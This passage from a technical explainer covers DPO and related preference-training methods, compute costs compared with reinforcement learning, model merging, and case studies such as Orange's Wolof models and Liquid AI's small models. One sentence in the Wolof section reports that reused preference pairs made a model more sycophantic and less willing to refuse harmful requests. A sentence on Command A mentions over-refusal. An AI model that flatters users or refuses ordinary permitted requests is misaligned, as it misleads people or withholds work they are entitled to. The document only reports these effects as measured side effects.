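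## Small models and small budgets

Online reinforcement learning can correct a model's mistakes as they appear, but it has to generate new answers throughout training, which takes hardware that many developers don't have. DPO can run on one or two GPUs, so groups with little compute still use it, including one that adapted models to Wolof, a language with little digital text. DPO has also been common in models small enough for a phone, although some companies with plenty of compute now train their small models without it.

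### Where the cost of reinforcement learning comes from

If a 10,000-token answer already exists, the model can process all its tokens in parallel. One forward pass gives the log-probability of each token, and a backward pass then gives the gradient. Generating the same answer takes 10,000 passes in sequence, because the model needs each token before it can predict the next. A GPU can work on many answers at once, but each pass still adds only one token to each.

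DPO training can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel, because both answers in a preference pair already exist. The developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and store them. GRPO also trains on finished answers, but the model has to generate them first and a reward function has to score them.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines with H100 GPUs to generate answers and 8 to train on them. The training machines still waited for data 75% of the time. In one typical run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they used 7 machines to generate answers and 2 to train, and generation used about 14 times as much compute as training.

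Uneven answer lengths make this worse. Olmo's answers averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. If every machine had waited for the longest answer in its batch, up to 54% of the generation capacity would have been wasted, so the team started a new answer whenever one finished. The reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days. The team later repeated it on newer infrastructure in 6 days, with similar results.

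Some of the generated answers also don't contribute to training, because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers all score the same. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct about 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). The Olmo team therefore had the smaller model try each prompt eight times before training and dropped the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. At a 62.5% success rate, only about 2% of groups are all right or all wrong. The filter saves compute during the run but requires another round of generation beforehand.

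Scoring also needs separate infrastructure. The Olmo team ran code tests on a cloud service because a single program could use more memory than the team's machines had to spare. The team also hosted a 32-billion-parameter judge model for chat prompts.

DPO also needs generated answers, unless someone has already published suitable pairs, but a developer can generate them once and reuse them in every later run. The Olmo team couldn't test reinforcement learning as thoroughly as DPO because each experiment was long and expensive, and for the 32-billion-parameter model it reused the data mixture it had developed for the smaller model.

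### How large the difference is

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of information extraction, compares training times for SFT, DPO and GRPO at a scale that a university group could afford. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Three passes through the data took an estimated 11 hours for SFT and 33 hours for DPO, each on one H100. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, which is five to ten times as many as DPO.

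The ratio for the smallest Tülu 3 model, 6.5 to 1, is in the same range. Training on long reasoning takes far more compute. If Olmo's six-day run used the same nine machines, with the usual eight GPUs in each, it took around 10,000 GPU-hours, about 20 times as much as reinforcement learning for the slightly larger Tülu model. Since the turn to reasoning models, DPO therefore takes less compute relative to the main alternative, even though the method hasn't changed.

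At the largest scale, reinforcement learning can use more compute than pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining the Beam model took 22 days on 6,144 GPUs. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs of the same type and produced over 100 million attempts. If all the GPUs were busy throughout, reinforcement learning used about twice as much compute as pretraining. For every GPU training the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated answers.

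Online DPO loses much of DPO's savings in compute because it also generates answers during training. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this compute by choosing prompts before the model answers them. Earlier selection methods generated answers to every prompt, then kept the pairs with the widest gap in reward. This saves training time but not generation time, and a wide gap is of little use if the model already ranks the pair correctly.

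DOTA looks for preference pairs that would produce a large gradient, a sign that the model hasn't yet learned the preference. Calculating the gradient exactly would require both the model and its reference. In online training the two stay close, so DOTA ignores the reference and estimates the gradient from the probability the current model assigns to each answer. It works in rounds and generates answers for only a small subset of the prompts. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the total cost to about a third without lowering performance across 13 tasks.

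### Adapting a model to Wolof on one or two GPUs

The cheapest way to use DPO is to start from preference pairs that another group has published. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting a model's training data, repeated the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on eight GPUs. Researchers at the French telecommunications company Orange used the same pairs on less hardware for an unrelated purpose.

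*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) adapts five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to Wolof. The language has 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. Orange wanted customer service models that it could run locally. The team could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text, too few for further pretraining, so it used SFT on 446,000 examples instead. These were mostly English and French material machine-translated into Wolof and human-written French–Wolof sentence pairs.

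SFT taught the models Wolof but weakened some of their other abilities. The 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score, for example, fell from 0.63 to 0.40. To recover such losses, the team ran DPO on 233,804 pairs from the Olmo 3 Instruct data. About 98% of the pairs are in English and none are in Wolof. Each run used one H200 or two H100s and took from about a day for the smallest models to eight days for the largest, so no run used more than 384 GPU-hours. Runs on the smallest model were short enough for the team to try four learning rates and six values of $\beta$ before checking the two best combinations on the 8-billion-parameter model.

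The team also tested model merging, which averages the weights of several checkpoints and needs no training. One merge combined 60% of the SFT model with 40% of the original Qwen model, and another combined the original, SFT and DPO models in equal parts. Scores are scaled so that random answers would get 0 and the maximum is 1. The overall score covers 63 tasks, 35 of which involve Wolof.

| Model | Score | Original | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + merging | All three |
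|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Overall | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| | Wolof generation | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8B | Overall | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| | Wolof generation | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 4B | Overall | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −1.53 | −1.52 |
| | Wolof generation | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | −7.74 | −7.69 |
| 1.7B | Overall | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | −1.68 |
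| | Wolof generation | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −7.94 |
| 0.6B | Overall | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | −2.24 |
| | Wolof generation | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −10.41 |

SFT produced nearly all of the gain in Wolof. DPO added 0.02 to 0.05 to the overall score of every model except the smallest. At 14 billion parameters, merging helped much more than DPO, and running DPO before merging did not change the overall score. The two methods did equally well at 8 billion. At 4 billion, merging broke the model, while DPO gave the best result. Neither method improved the smallest model, and both made its Wolof generation clearly worse. The team suspects that each size needs its own settings. It ran most configurations only once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

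DPO on English pairs didn't damage the four larger models' Wolof, and it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score for understanding Wolof from 0.28 to 0.32. One likely reason is that many Wolof tasks require an answer in a fixed format, such as a label or a list. The model's formatting score rose from 0.33 to 0.38 during DPO, so it may have lost fewer points to badly formed answers without understanding Wolof any better.

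DPO also recovered about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's loss in instruction following, raising the score from 0.40 to 0.52. It didn't improve tool calling, where SFT had cut the score from 0.67 to 0.35. Lecorvé and colleagues found that the models called tools even when they needed none. The SFT data probably caused this, because the team had kept only public examples in which the model calls at least one tool. The Olmo pairs have no category for tool use, so they couldn't correct this. Pairs in which a direct answer is preferred to a needless tool call might have corrected it, since Thomson Reuters used pairs to train the opposite behavior.

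The borrowed pairs had made Olmo more sycophantic and less likely to refuse harmful requests. The safety scores of the four larger Wolof models changed by no more than 0.01 during DPO, but only one of the four safety tasks measures refusals, and the team didn't test for sycophancy. A team that reuses a public dataset avoids the cost of building one but still has to check for side effects.

In a blind test with twelve Wolof speakers, the finished 8-billion-parameter model had a 57% chance of winning a comparison, against 67% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for the original Qwen model. The test measured the effect of the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

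### Models for phones and laptops

Liquid AI designs models to run on phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters that went through SFT, then preference alignment, then model merging. Liquid AI chose DPO and related methods to balance good results against how quickly it could run new experiments.

To build the pairs, the team started with about a million conversations from existing datasets. For each conversation, the SFT model generated five new answers, which were added to the one or two already in the data. A jury of language models scored all the answers. The best became the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one, with ties going to the model's own answers. For instruction-following tasks, the team also revised the chosen answers. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering.

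In his lecture, Lambert calls this data "semi-online". Some of the answers came from the model being trained, but its SFT checkpoint generated them all before DPO began, and the team didn't refresh them. By the definitions used here, the training was therefore offline with some on-policy data.

The loss comes in several versions, all of which divide each answer's reward by its length, as the losses for Thomson and Apertus also do. Let $|y|$ be the number of tokens in an answer and $\bar r(y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)/|y|$ its average reward per token. One version is

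$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\bar r(y_c) - \bar r(y_r) - m\big) - \lambda\,\big[\sigma(\bar r(y_c)) - \sigma(\bar r(y_r))\big],$$

with $m = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. If both are zero, this is DPO with averaged log-ratios. The margin $m$ makes the loss demand a slightly larger lead for the chosen answer.

The term with $\lambda$ counteracts likelihood displacement. Suppose the chosen answer has an average reward of 1 and the rejected one −1. The lead is 2, and the difference in the square brackets is $0.73 - 0.27 = 0.46$. If both answers become less likely and their rewards fall to −1 and −3, the lead is still 2, but the difference shrinks to $0.27 - 0.05 = 0.22$. The loss is therefore lower when the chosen answer gains probability.

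*Limite 1B* (2026) explains why it divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length when training its model of about a billion parameters. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The sum over tokens has risen by 4 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one, which looks like a clear preference, but the average per token has risen equally for both. The sum therefore partly rewards length, which is a particular drawback on a phone because every extra token makes the user wait. Limite uses the averaged loss with $\beta = 5$, the same value as LFM2.

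LFM2's preference stage was short. The team made two passes through the data with 2,048 pairs per update, which comes to about 680 updates. They also limited conversations to 1,024 tokens, which saves compute but rules out long reasoning.

Lambert says a final round of RLVR follows this stage, but the *LFM2 Technical Report* describes no such round. His description fits the next generation better. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5*, the company trained LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct with SFT, preference alignment and then large-scale reinforcement learning.

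LFM2 scores well for its size. The 1.2-billion-parameter model gets 74.9 on IFEval, for example, compared with 74.0 for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. However, Liquid AI reports scores only for the finished models, so the contribution of DPO is unknown.

### Breaking out of loops

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) isolates DPO's effect on "doom looping", the company's term for when a model gets stuck repeating the same text and never reaches an answer. This is common in small reasoning models. SFT on good reasoning hardly reduced it, probably because the examples never show the model what to avoid.

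For each prompt, the team had the SFT model write six answers, five with some randomness and one by always picking the most likely token. A judge model scored them and selected the best as the chosen answer. If any of the six contained a loop, the team used a looping answer as the rejected one, regardless of its score; otherwise, it used the answer with the lowest score. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, penalizing repeated phrases early in training.

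| Stage | Answers stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Before SFT | 15.74% |
| After SFT | 14.98% |
| After DPO | 4.32% |
| After RLVR | 0.36% |

DPO accounted for almost three quarters of the improvement after SFT. Loops work well as the bad examples in preference pairs because they are easy to detect and the model produces plenty of them, so nobody has to write them by hand. Online DPO similarly removed most of Apertus's degenerate answers, but Liquid AI got a large effect from answers it had collected only once.

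Removing the loops is hard to classify as a change in manner or in ability, because looping is a fault in how the model writes but also stops it from finishing the problem. RLVR might have removed the loops without DPO, since an unfinished answer gets no reward. But the model would have generated many looping tokens first, and generating tokens is the part of RLVR that takes the most compute.

### Small models with larger budgets

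By August 2026 Liquid AI had dropped the preference stage from one of its new small models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* describes a switch to the specialist recipe that Xiaomi and others use for larger models. The company first trains each specialist with SFT and RLVR. The general model then writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of the right specialist for each prompt, a method called on-policy distillation. The last stage is reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

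In January, the company had seen no significant benefit from a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher and student use different tokenizers. The new specialists all start from the student's own SFT checkpoint, so they share its tokenizer and their feedback stays close to what the student already writes.

The new model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs on a phone, but the company pretrained it on about 34 trillion tokens and had to train six kinds of specialist before it could distil them. A team with two GPUs couldn't follow this recipe, even for a model this small.

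The software company JetBrains trained a model for programmers with no preference stage either. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token so that it runs quickly on one GPU. JetBrains pretrained it on 10.6 trillion tokens, then used SFT, followed by RLVR on mathematics and coding tasks. The company made one version that answers directly and one that reasons first, and used RLVR for both.

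Programs can check both kinds of task, so JetBrains had a reliable reward without anyone comparing answers. This probably explains why the recipe has no preference stage, though Mellum 2 is also meant for conversation, which has no such check. The recipe relies on SFT to train the model for conversation.

Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use other methods with higher peak performance. He also expects DPO to help less in cleaner recipes than in ones like Olmo's, which combine data from many teacher models. Smaller teams still choose DPO, and not only because they lack alternatives. Hugging Face used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning on SmolLM3, and Limite 1B was trained with DPO as recently as November 2026.

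The Orange team has also started working with GRPO. It wants the Wolof models to act as agents, which depends on calling tools correctly. DPO on Olmo's pairs did not restore that ability.

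## Combining DPO with model merging

Averaging model weights improved one of the Orange team's Wolof models as much as DPO did, and it improved the largest one more than DPO did. Other developers use the two together. Some average several preference-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) to get one steadier model. Some mix a preference-tuned checkpoint with an earlier one to restore an ability that training had damaged. Cohere instead merges specialist models first, then uses preference training to repair and polish the result. Experiments on small models suggest that the weight changes from DPO interfere with one another less than those from SFT.

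### Adding and averaging weights

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and merging does arithmetic on two or more such lists. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{start}}.$$

Adding $\lambda\tau$ to the starting weights gives a new model. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $\lambda = 0.5$ applies half of every change, and a negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

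Linear merging takes a weighted average of two checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B.$$

If B was trained from A, this equals $\theta_A + \alpha\tau$, so averaging a model with its own ancestor just shrinks the task vector. Here is an example with three made-up weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
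| After DPO | 0.54 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Task vector | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Merge of 75% DPO and 25% SFT | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.07 |

The merge keeps three quarters of every change that DPO made. If a second DPO run from the same SFT checkpoint uses different pairs and has the task vector (0, 0.06, 0.04), averaging the two DPO models keeps half of each change to the first two weights. The changes to the third weight cancel, so the merged model loses whatever they contributed. This is interference, and a larger $\lambda$ doesn't remove it.

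A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. But half the change in weights need not produce half the change in behaviour, and Orange's merges of its 4-billion-parameter model failed completely. Ilharco and colleagues got much better results when they fine-tuned an image model on eight classification tasks and added the task vectors in pairs. The combined models kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned on single tasks, on average, and adding all eight vectors kept 91.2%. They also trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and hardly affected its general language modelling.

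### How SmolLM3 got its long-context ability back

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason first, was made partly by mixing in an earlier checkpoint. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the company first extended the pretrained model to handle long documents, then trained it on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning, then ran SFT. It then did preference training, using the Tülu 3 pairs for direct answers and new pairs for reasoning. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reasoning answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The Olmo team used the same two models for Olmo 3 Think.

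The loss was anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. In the version meant for chosen answers that are better than the student's own, which one would expect from a teacher ten times its size, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_r)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c)\big).$$

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, whereas the APO loss has a separate term for each answer, much like the extra term in Liquid AI's loss. In the first section's example, the DPO loss was 0.40 whether the chosen answer became more or less likely. The APO loss is −0.17 if it becomes more likely and −0.16 if it becomes less likely, so APO slightly favors making it more likely. Each term also flattens out as its answer moves far from the reference model, which limits how much any one answer can keep changing the model. In Hugging Face's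 internal tests, APO gave better benchmark results than DPO.

After preference training, scores rose in mathematics, science, coding, chat, instruction following and other languages, but fell on RULER, a benchmark of how well a model uses very long inputs. The company traced the drop mainly to the reasoning stage before SFT. Preference training could not have repaired it, since the model is meant to handle 128,000 tokens and the preference data stopped at 24,000. Few of the available reasoning examples were longer than that.

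Hugging Face therefore merged in two steps. It averaged the APO checkpoints into what developers call a model soup, then combined 90% of the soup with 10% of an earlier checkpoint that was good at long inputs. Because the reasoning stage had caused most of the damage, that checkpoint probably came from before it. The merge can be written as

$$0.9\,\theta_{\text{soup}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{early}} = \theta_{\text{soup}} - 0.1\,(\theta_{\text{soup}} - \theta_{\text{early}}),$$

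so it takes back a tenth of everything that training had changed since the earlier checkpoint, including the reasoning and the preferences. That was enough to recover the base model's RULER score at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. Hugging Face writes that the merged model kept its performance on a wide range of other tasks, but doesn't give the separate effect of the soup, so the averaging may have contributed little.

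SmolLM3's developers did the merge last. It repaired damage that DPO mostly had not caused, and the same method works after other kinds of training. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model that NVIDIA shrank from 12 to about 9 billion parameters and then trained with DPO, GRPO, a short round of distillation and RLHF. The RLHF stage improved chat but lowered other scores, and merging the checkpoints from before and after RLHF in equal parts recovered the losses. Both checkpoints had already been through DPO, so the merge halved the changes from RLHF and kept those from DPO.

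In this recipe, NVIDIA used DPO to train tool use, which DPO had not restored in the Wolof models. NVIDIA had the current model attempt office tasks that take several tool calls, checked the final state of a database to see whether each attempt had succeeded, and paired successful attempts with failed ones. It repeated this with fresh attempts from each new checkpoint. DPO and GRPO together produced most of the gains in tool use and instruction following.

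*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) shows that merging doesn't need a preference stage. Its developers merged three checkpoints from SFT and GRPO, weighted 30%, 30% and 40%. The later GRPO checkpoints were better at tool use and at answering from company documents but slightly worse at contest mathematics, and the merge balanced these abilities.

### Merging experts first and polishing afterwards

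*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, trained a model with 111 billion parameters. Its post-training alternates between one model and several:

1. SFT and preference training produce a general model that follows instructions.
2. Six copies of it become experts through SFT, in code, mathematics, safety, other languages, answering from retrieved documents, and long inputs.
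3. A linear merge combines the six into one model.
4. Six new experts start from that model and train on preference pairs or checkable rewards, and a second merge combines them.
5. A polishing phase works on the merged model as a whole.

In the fourth step, Cohere trained the multilingual expert using plain DPO with an added SFT term. Averaging runs that differed only in random seed had slightly helped this expert during SFT, but not after DPO. Cohere trained the safety expert with IPO, a close relative of DPO that did about equally well in its tests. It used preference pairs to train this expert for helpfulness and an equally weighted SFT term to train it for safety. Cohere found preference training crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than SFT at making the model safer, which fits the results for Olmo 3 Instruct.

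On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the experts. It stayed within 2.5% of the best expert on most measures, and its performance dropped most on code. Cohere chose the merge weights manually by trial and error, and more complicated merging methods brought no significant improvement. Testing each candidate took more effort than making it, because the company tracked about 500 measures.

The experts also had to stay compatible, so all of them started from the same model and each trained on a little data from the other fields. Even small inconsistencies in style or formatting between experts were enough to cause problems when they were merged, and the expert with the best reasoning scores sometimes merged poorly. The 2026 recipes that distil many specialists into one model solve the same problem with further training instead of averaging.

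Merging doesn't guarantee a good set of weights. Cohere found that a few SFT steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than usual, raised many of the merged model's scores to or above the experts' level. The polishing phase also starts with SFT, on the best of four sampled answers to each prompt. It then alternates between offline preference training and online reinforcement learning until human ratings stop improving. According to *Command A*, a regression in one round was likely to be corrected in the next.

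The offline rounds used self-improving robust preference optimization (SRPO), another relative of DPO. SRPO trains the model together with a reviser that tries to improve its answers, and the model learns to write answers that the reviser can't improve. Cohere had compared SRPO with DPO and two other losses while training the first general model, and SRPO did best.

People compared the model's answers with GPT-4o's before and after polishing, with ties counting as half a win:

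| Prompts | Merged experts | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General (350) | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning (150) | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code (300) | 30.0% | 46.8% |

The improvement on code is much larger than chance would explain with 300 prompts. The other two improvements are less certain, particularly the one on reasoning, which was measured on 150 prompts. The gains may reflect more than better style. Cohere designed the phase largely for tone and formatting, but the preference data also included right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and code that passed or failed its tests. The table combines the effects of SFT, SRPO and online reinforcement learning, so the share of the gains that came from preference pairs is unknown.

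### Why DPO's changes may interfere less

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether models trained with DPO merge better than models trained with SFT. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) separately on different preference datasets, then added the task vectors in pairs, choosing the scaling factor on held-out data. One pair combined the helpfulness and harmlessness portions of Anthropic's human preference data. The other combined the same helpfulness data with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers.

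| Tasks merged | Scored on | SFT alone | SFT merged | DPO alone | DPO merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful + harmless | Helpful | 0.631 | 0.521 | 0.668 | 0.641 |
| | Harmless | 0.625 | 0.523 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Helpful + UltraFeedback | Helpful | 0.631 | 0.518 | 0.668 | 0.632 |
| | UltraFeedback | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.572 | 0.558 |

Merging helpfulness with harmlessness lowered the DPO models' scores by about 0.03 and the SFT models' scores by 0.10 to 0.11. For one SFT result in the other pair, the paper lists a loss of 0.096, but the loss calculated from its scores is 0.113. Both figures are well above DPO's 0.036. If the scores are the share of preference pairs that a model ranks correctly, as their range suggests, guessing would score 0.5, and the SFT model would have lost about five sixths of its advantage over guessing on helpfulness, compared with about a sixth for the DPO model.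 Such a test would also favour DPO, which trains directly on ranking.

The proposed explanation is that DPO's changes are sparse, meaning that most of them are close to zero, so two task vectors seldom change the same weights by much. Sasaki and Sato assume that the gradients stay roughly as they were at the start of training. The total change in the weights is then

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big],$$

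where $\Phi_i$ is the direction in which pair $i$ pushes the weights, and $A_i$ is that pair's gradient weight added up over the whole run.

Both $A_i$ and $\Phi_i$ can make the total sparse. $A_i$ stops growing for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the harder pairs come to dominate. Where the chosen and rejected answers share tokens, their gradients largely cancel in $\Phi_i$, which doesn't happen in SFT because it has no rejected answer.

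The measurements support the second part better than the first. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a typical $\Phi_i$ were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT. Weight concentrated on hard pairs more slowly. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of pairs held 11% to 12% of the total weight, barely more than an equal share. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, their share rose to 44–52% after three passes. Olmo 3 Think's DPO stage made a single pass, so the concentration may have been weak there.

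Shared tokens may not be the whole reason for the cancellation either. The figures above still show sparsity, even though they come from UltraFeedback, where different models wrote the answers and the two answers in a pair probably share less wording than two samples from one model. Sasaki and Sato warn that the effect could weaken or vanish when two answers have nothing in common, and long reasoning from a large and a tiny Qwen model may come close to that.

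They also measured interference directly, as the overlap between one task's total change and the other task's average push. It was 11 to 35 times lower for DPO than for SFT. Scale may explain part of this gap, because the DPO vectors include the factor $\beta$ and the SFT vectors don't. But DPO also had less overlap in a comparison that scale doesn't affect. Among the 1% of weights that each task pushed hardest, 11% to 25% overlapped for DPO and 49% to 68% for SFT.

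Sasaki and Sato tested merging only on GPT-2 Medium. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they showed that DPO's weight changes were sparse, but not that this sparsity makes merging safer. Larger models may not need sparsity to merge well. Command A's first merge combined experts trained only with SFT, and Cohere found merging very stable at that size. Large changes to an expert's share of the merge moved scores in its field by only 2% to 3%. Sparsity might not distinguish DPO from reinforcement learning, because Sasaki and Sato cite work by Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning also changed only a small part of a model's weights.

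Sasaki and Sato find some support in two earlier studies of larger preference-tuned models, by Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) and Yang and colleagues (2025). In both, merging models trained on separate preferences worked as well as training one model on the mixed data, or better. This gives developers who want to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety after training a practical reason to train separate DPO models, whether or not sparsity explains the results.

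### A merged reference model for repeated DPO

Merging can also happen during DPO training. In iterative DPO, which Solar Open also used, each round uses new preference pairs, and the latest model usually becomes the reference for the next round. If some labels are wrong, the model learns those mistakes, and the next round starts from the damaged model.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) replace the DPO reference model with a weighted average of all the checkpoints so far. They freeze the checkpoints and learn only the averaging weights, by training the merged model to prefer the chosen answers. An extra term keeps the weights spread out. Without it, nearly all the weight went to a single checkpoint and the final win rate fell from 68.4% to 63.0%. The merged model serves only as the reference, and the final model comes from the last DPO round.

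When each round continues training from the latest model, using an older model as the reference changes how DPO weights its pairs. If the latest model is the reference, every pair starts the round with a margin of zero and a gradient weight of 0.5, even if earlier rounds already taught the same preference. If the reference is an older model, and the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses has grown by 10 since then, the margin starts at 1 and the weight at 0.27 with $\beta = 0.1$. The pair therefore pushes the model less in a direction it has already moved.

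Fu and Xue ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B with the helpfulness data from Anthropic, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10% of the pairs. GPT-4.1-nano judged how often each model beat the SFT model, on prompts from the same dataset and on UltraFeedback prompts:

| Method | Same dataset | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.5% | 57.4% |
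| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| sDPO (splits the data into successive rounds) | 61.8% | 55.3% |
| rDPO (corrects the loss for wrong labels) | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| Simple average as reference, round 3 | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Learned average as reference, round 3 | 68.4% | 58.7% |

Ordinary iterative DPO got worse in the third round, and using a merged reference model prevented this. Simple averaging gave slightly less than half of the improvement on the original dataset and most of it on UltraFeedback. The advantage over rDPO, which needs no merging, was 2.5 points on the original dataset and 0.8 on UltraFeedback.

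Protection from wrong labels can't be the only reason for the gain, because the merged reference raised the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% even with no labels swapped. With 30% swapped, the merged reference raised it from 53.2% to 58.9%. With half swapped, the labels carry no information, and both methods ended at about 50%.

The experiments cover one small model and about 12,000 training pairs. The method also requires a developer to keep every earlier checkpoint and generate new answers for several rounds.

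## Vision, speech and image generation

Developers also use DPO for models that process images, video or speech, or that generate images and sound. Preference pairs have some practical advantages there. Generating new answers about a long video takes a lot of compute, so it helps to train on existing ones. When a model describes objects that aren't in a picture, that description can serve as the rejected answer. People who couldn't score how natural a voice sounds can usually tell which of two recordings sounds better. Even so, several developers have since added online training after the offline stage or replaced the offline stage with it.

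### The cost of long visual inputs

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on a model that takes in text, images, video and audio, reports that a 512-frame video becomes about 141,000 input tokens and that the model takes 8 seconds to produce the first token of its answer. Two compression methods cut the input to 42,000 tokens and the delay to 5.3 seconds, but lower accuracy by about half a point.

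While a model generates an answer about a video, it must keep the processed video in memory and attend to it for every token, which limits how many answers a GPU can generate at once. DPO also requires processing the video, but it doesn't require generating answers during training. NVIDIA narrows this gap in its reinforcement learning by having all 16 answers sampled for each prompt share one copy of the visual input.

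### Mixed preference optimization

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who build the InternVL family of vision-language models, found another reason to use preference pairs. Their InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with figures, when it answered directly, but 56.8 when it reasoned step by step. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute the drop to supervised fine-tuning, during which the model predicts each token from correct preceding text. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and these accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

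Preference pairs made from the model's own answers can address this, but plain DPO on a large dataset sometimes left the model repeating itself or unable to reason sensibly. The team therefore combined three losses in mixed preference optimization (MPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{qual}} + w_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}.$$

The weights $w$ set the share of each term. The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss, with the image as part of the prompt. The quality loss comes from binary classifier optimization (BCO), which judges each answer on its own:

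$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{qual}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_c) - \delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - \beta\Delta(y_r)\big).$$

It pushes the implicit reward of the chosen answer above a threshold $\delta$ and that of the rejected answer below it. The threshold is a moving average of earlier rewards. The generation loss is SFT on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{\log \pi(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}.$$

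In the first section's example of likelihood displacement, with $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss was 0.40 whether the chosen answer had gained 2 units of log-probability or lost 3. The quality loss, with a threshold of zero, is lower when the chosen answer gains probability (1.07) than when it loses it (1.17).

But if the same shift affects the whole dataset, the threshold moves too. Once it reaches the average of the two rewards, which is −0.15 in the first case and −0.65 in the second, the quality loss is 1.07 in both. Only the generation loss still differs, and for a chosen answer of 100 tokens it is 1.20 when the answer has become more likely and 1.25 when it has become less likely.

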